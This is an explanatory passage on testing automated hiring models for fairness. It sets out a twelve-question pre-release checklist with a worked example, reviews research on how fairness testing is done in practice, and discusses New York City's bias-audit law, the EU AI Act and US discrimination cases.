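Monitoring still finds harm only after it has begun. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can really be established only after it has occurred. The employer should therefore decide before release who can suspend the model, and should keep rejected applications long enough for recruiters to reconsider them if the model turns out to be faulty.

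## Questions to ask before deployment

An employer can find many of the faults described so far before anyone loses an interview because of them, if it asks about every stage of the pipeline and is willing to delay the release. The questions below follow the pipeline from the choice of label to the handling of appeals. Each can be answered with a test or document, and each has a result that should stop the release.

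| | Question | Test or document | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the label measure what the employer cares about? | A written goal, and a second measure of good work for a sample of staff | One group does clearly better work than another at the same score |
| 2 | Who is missing from the records? | Counts by group at each step from applicant to rated employee | The test set has too few people from a group, and no recruiter will read that group's applications |
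| 3 | Does the model rely on information it won't have in use? | The date each feature becomes known, and a test on the latest year | A feature postdates the decision, or accuracy drops on the latest year |
| 4 | Does a preparation step change who is selected? | The removal test on each step | A step widens a gap by more than retraining does, and nobody can justify the step |
| 5 | Would another training run decide differently? | About 20 runs with different seeds | Any run breaks a group limit |
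| 6 | Do groups, or combinations of groups, fare differently? | Selection and error rates with confidence intervals | A rate breaks its limit, or the interval is too wide to tell |
| 7 | Do the results hold for each job and site? | The same rates, calculated separately | One job or site fails, even if the total passes |
| 8 | Is the tested version the one that will run? | The same records sent through the live service | More decisions change than the noise floor allows |
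| 9 | Do irrelevant changes alter the result? | Paired tests of names, file types and suspected proxies | The gap or the number of flips exceeds its limit |
| 10 | What do recruiters do with the score? | A pilot with the screen they will use | The final decisions break a group limit |
| 11 | Who will notice a later failure, and who can switch the model off? | A monitoring plan, a named person and a rehearsal | Nobody has the authority, or the rehearsal fails |
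| 12 | Can a rejected applicant get a mistake corrected? | A trial appeal about a deliberate error | The appeal doesn't reach someone who can change the decision |

Several of these tests require access to the model or its training data. If a vendor refuses access, the employer should treat the refusal as a failed answer.

The last two questions need no statistics, but the answers affect how much damage an undetected fault can do. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide to documenting machine-learning systems, suggests recording who is responsible for updating a model, what triggers an update and what happens if that person leaves. It also suggests archiving old versions, which the employer would need to find out why the model rejected someone six months ago.

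### Setting the limits in advance

The employer should define words such as "clearly" and "too few" in the table with numbers before anyone runs the tests. Otherwise the people who built the model can choose limits they already know it will pass. Suppose a bad model has only a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation by luck. A team that tries five independent evaluations and reports the best one has a 67% chance of a pass (1 − 0.8⁵). Real evaluations usually share records, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 20%.

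Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. One study found that many developers ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model.

Limits on a model's errors should be based on the consequences of a mistake, not on what the model can achieve. If 1,000 well-qualified women apply each year and their true positive rate is 5 percentage points lower than men's, 50 of them miss an interview they would have received at the men's rate. Managers can discuss whether 50 is acceptable more easily than "equal opportunity".

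A model that the employer updates regularly needs both a fixed limit on its error rate and a limit on how much that rate can change between releases. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist by Google engineers, gives the example of requiring an error rate below 5% for a particular group of users and a change of less than 1% since the last release. The limit on change catches a sudden drop in performance. The fixed limit is still necessary because ten releases could each add 0.9 percentage points of error, 9 points in total, without breaking the limit on change.

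The employer also has to decide what to do when the evidence is weak. Suppose it will stop a release only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. The model selects 380 of 760 applicants educated in the country and 14 of 40 educated abroad. The ratio is 0.70, but z is 1.85, so the model passes. Under this rule, the same disparity is less likely to stop a release when the affected group is smaller.

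For a release decision, it is safer to require that the whole 95% interval for the ratio lie above 0.8. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the selection rates and *k₁* and *k₂* the numbers of people selected, the interval is approximately

ratio × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √[ (1 − s₁)/k₁ + (1 − s₂)/k₂ ]

For applicants educated abroad, the range is 0.46 to 1.07, so the employer knows very little about how the model treats them. Even if the model's true selection rate for this group were also 50%, a sample of 40 would fail the rule about two times in three. Recruiters should therefore read all of this group's applications until the employer has more results.

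Setting limits in advance shouldn't stop anyone from acting on an unexpected result. If a tester discovers that the file type affects scores, the employer should deal with it even if nobody set a limit for file types. If the employer loosens a limit after seeing the results, it should record the old limit, the new one, the reason and who approved the change.

### The hiring model's results

Suppose the employer sets its limits and then runs all twelve checks on the hiring model. The limits and results below are invented, and some of the results come from examples in earlier sections:

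| | Limit set in advance | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label | At equal scores, men's and women's work differs by at most 5 points in 100 when assessors don't see names | Women's work is 9 points better (interval 6 to 12) | Fail |
| 2. Missing people | At least 100 test records per group | 40 for people educated abroad | Fail |
| 3. Leakage | No features from after hiring, and at least 79% accuracy on the latest year | None, and 81% | Pass |
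| 4. Preparation | No step widens the selection gap by more than 2 points | Dropping incomplete records widens it by 4 | Fail |
| 5. Retraining | A selection gap of at most 10 points in every run | 13 to 22 points | Fail |
| 6. Groups | An impact ratio with its whole interval above 0.8 | 0.65 (0.55 to 0.78) | Fail |
| 7. Jobs | The same limit for each job | Three of four jobs fail | Fail |
| 8. Live version | At most 5 flips in 800 | 31 after quantization | Fail |
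| 9. Paired tests | A name gap within 1 point, and at most 5 flips in 800 from changing the file type | 0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.9), but 48 flips | Fail |
| 10. Recruiters | A final impact ratio with its whole interval above 0.8 | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.95) | Fail |
| 11. Monitoring | Staff can return to the old process within a day | They did so in a rehearsal | Pass |
| 12. Appeal | An answer within ten working days | The message went to a mailbox nobody reads | Fail |

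The employer should not release this model. Recruiters raised the impact ratio to 0.81, but that doesn't show the process as a whole was nearly fair, because with 300 women in the pilot, the true ratio could easily be 0.75. The recruiters also had to read the applications that the model had rejected, which is the work the employer bought the model to avoid.

The employer can easily fix some of the faults by assigning someone to the mailbox, removing the file type from the features, keeping incomplete records and running the model without quantization. These changes would not correct the managers' ratings, which understate women's work. The employer should fix the label first, because the true positive rates and accuracy figures mean little until it is right, and a new label could change the results of every other test that involves the model.

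Suppose assessors grade work samples from 1,500 employees, and developers train a new model on those grades. They test it on 500 men and 300 women whose data they didn't use to develop it, and it selects 48% of the men and 43% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.90, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.05, so the model still doesn't meet the limit. Calculating selection rates doesn't require grades, so the employer can test the model on this year's applicants without showing anyone the results. If the rates stay the same among 2,000 men and 1,200 women, the interval narrows to between 0.83 and 0.97, and the model passes.

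For now, the employer should therefore fix the model rather than abandon it, because it knows what caused several of the failures and has not yet tried a better label. It should also decide now when it would give up, for example if the new model fails the group limits in the second round, or if a short questionnaire with a simple scoring rule finds good workers equally well. Breck and colleagues include a comparison with a simpler model among their tests.

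### How testers work in practice

Few organizations seem to test as thoroughly as the ML Test Score recommends. It has 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it, and its final score is the lowest of the four totals. When Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google, no test was used by more than 80% of them. Only one of the 28 tests is specifically about the treatment of protected groups, so a team that skipped it but automated everything else would still score 6 out of 7.

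de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company about four AI projects, including one on face recognition and another that translates sign language. Their testing was mostly improvised. They tried the system on people with different skin tones, altered images, or generated artificial examples of people missing from the data. Several relied on accuracy and related measures, although one pointed out that accuracy can be misleading when the data are unbalanced. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, and professional testers had little part in it. Some interviewees said that pressure to deliver quickly had kept them from investigating bias in depth.

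Deng and colleagues' review is more encouraging. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never tested for fairness, or did so only after a public complaint, but many in later studies worked at companies with established procedures. Both accounts can be right. The interviews come from one company and lasted only 15 to 25 minutes each, while some of the reviewed studies focused on fairness specialists, who are more likely to work where such procedures exist. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies found that people doing this work often lacked the necessary expertise or training.

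Better tools could help, but many existing ones are hard to use. In *From Literature to Practice* (2024), Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues tried 41 fairness-testing tools from the research literature, allowing two hours to get each one working. Only five met their criteria. The five did not include Themis or CheckList, the tools for generating test cases, and two of them, FairRepair and RULER, are mainly designed to change a model rather than find out how it treats people.

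The test shows what a busy tester is likely to experience, but two hours is a short time for research software, and the result doesn't mean the other 36 are useless. IBM's AIF360 also failed to qualify, yet it is one of the best-known toolkits, and Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly use such toolkits.

A team that installs a fairness tool still has to decide how to use it. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public code repositories that used 13 fairness libraries, along with 4,212 messages about problems with the libraries. Users struggled to decide what fairness meant in their case, which method to use and how to check whether it had worked. Software can calculate both an impact ratio and an equalized odds difference, but the employer has to decide which one matters for its applicants.

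Research may not fill this gap soon. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies and found that most came from universities, with little industry involvement, and that their methods were far from ready for commercial use. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes a chatbot that reads a test plan and suggests in plain language what is missing. For the sign-language translator, it pointed out that the plan had no older signers. The researchers tried the chatbot on only two systems and did not measure whether its suggestions led testers to find more faults.

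### Whether checklists reduce harm

No study seems to have shown that a fairness checklist reduces harm. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analyzed 37 publications that evaluated 27 checklists, software toolkits and similar aids. Most of the evaluations were small studies of whether people found a tool easy to use. They did not establish whether using the tool changed how companies built their systems or what happened to the people those systems judged. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment.

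A convincing study would assign a checklist to some projects at random, then have outsiders measure the disparities and errors of every project after release. This would be difficult, because few companies run enough similar projects and some harms take years to appear. Berman and colleagues point to education as a field with more experience of such problems. There, a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence on whether new teaching methods work.

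The case for the twelve questions is therefore indirect. Individual tests on the list have found serious faults, such as the health program's cost label, and having a list makes it less likely that everyone forgets to run them. But the list could also do harm by making a bad model look well tested. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people worried that their own work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. This risk is greatest when no answer can delay the release, so the table gives a result for each question that should stop the release.

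### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires bias audits of some automated hiring and promotion tools. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use such a tool unless it has been audited within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

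The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means relying only on the tool's output, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. The imaginary employer interviews everyone who scores 0.60 or more, so the law would cover its model for jobs in the city. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several might decide that the law doesn't apply.

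An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no pass mark. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for the results because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116 audits from 31 organizations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. The remaining companies haven't necessarily broken the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the law, uses "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell a violation from a lawful decision not to publish, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether their tools are covered.

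In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because those reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, so the 4% that were not above 0.8 average more than one per report.

The audits can also understate the disparity that an employer's cutoff produces. For a tool that gives scores, the law requires auditors to compare the shares of each group that score above the median, whatever cutoff the employer uses. In the earlier example, two groups had average scores of 0.52 and 0.50. If the groups are the same size, the audit ratio would be 0.85, but the actual ratio for an employer with a cutoff of 0.65 would be 0.69.

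Missing data create another problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates a group could have. If *x* people have no recorded group,

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and an unknown number of another 50 people whose sex is missing from the data. The published ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. If all 50 are women, the true ratio could be between 0.60 and 1.27. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure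 was 28%.

Some audits may contain almost no information about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers and use test data when there isn't enough real data. At least one audit relied on scores from a random number generator. Such scores differ between groups only by chance, so they can't show how the tool treats anyone.

Enforcement has also been weak. New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's summary. The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

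### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. The Act's main duties fall on whoever develops a system, including an employer that builds one for its own use. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and record their assumptions about what the data measure. This record covers much of the first question on the list.

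Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state that level. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so a developer could choose lenient ones. Developers of hiring systems can generally assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

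These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is August 2, 2028.

### Liability in the United States

US federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed them to give such cases low priority, and in 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But courts don't have to follow that opinion. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue.

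Employers can also break the law by reacting to a disparity too late. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial disparity in the scores. The court added that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Although the case did not involve machine learning, it gives employers a legal reason to test a model before it scores real applicants.

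In *Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched case in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected more than 100 of his applications. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so a vendor may be liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. New York's audits cover sex and race but not age or disability, so they would not have tested the age-discrimination claim.

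### The case for and against mandatory audits

Applicants can't audit a hiring model themselves, and a vendor has little reason to publish bad results unless the law requires it. A legal duty can also help testers within a company. Deng and colleagues found that people who wanted more time or staff for this work often got managers' attention by pointing to regulation. Even New York's flawed audits gave researchers figures that no one outside the companies would otherwise have seen.

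One objection to narrow audits is that they can be worse than none if people mistake them for proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers also choose and pay their auditors, who may hesitate to fail a tool if it could lose them a customer. Audits burden small companies more than large ones, and money spent on calculating a required ratio isn't available for checking the label.

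New York's experience is a stronger argument against its particular rules than against mandatory audits in general. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public collection, keep old versions available, identify the version of the tool and cover more protected groups. A stronger law would also require results for each job at the cutoff the employer uses. These changes would make audits more informative, but they would not show that audits reduce discrimination. To find that out, a city would need to compare hiring outcomes before and after the law took effect, preferably alongside those in a similar city without such a law.
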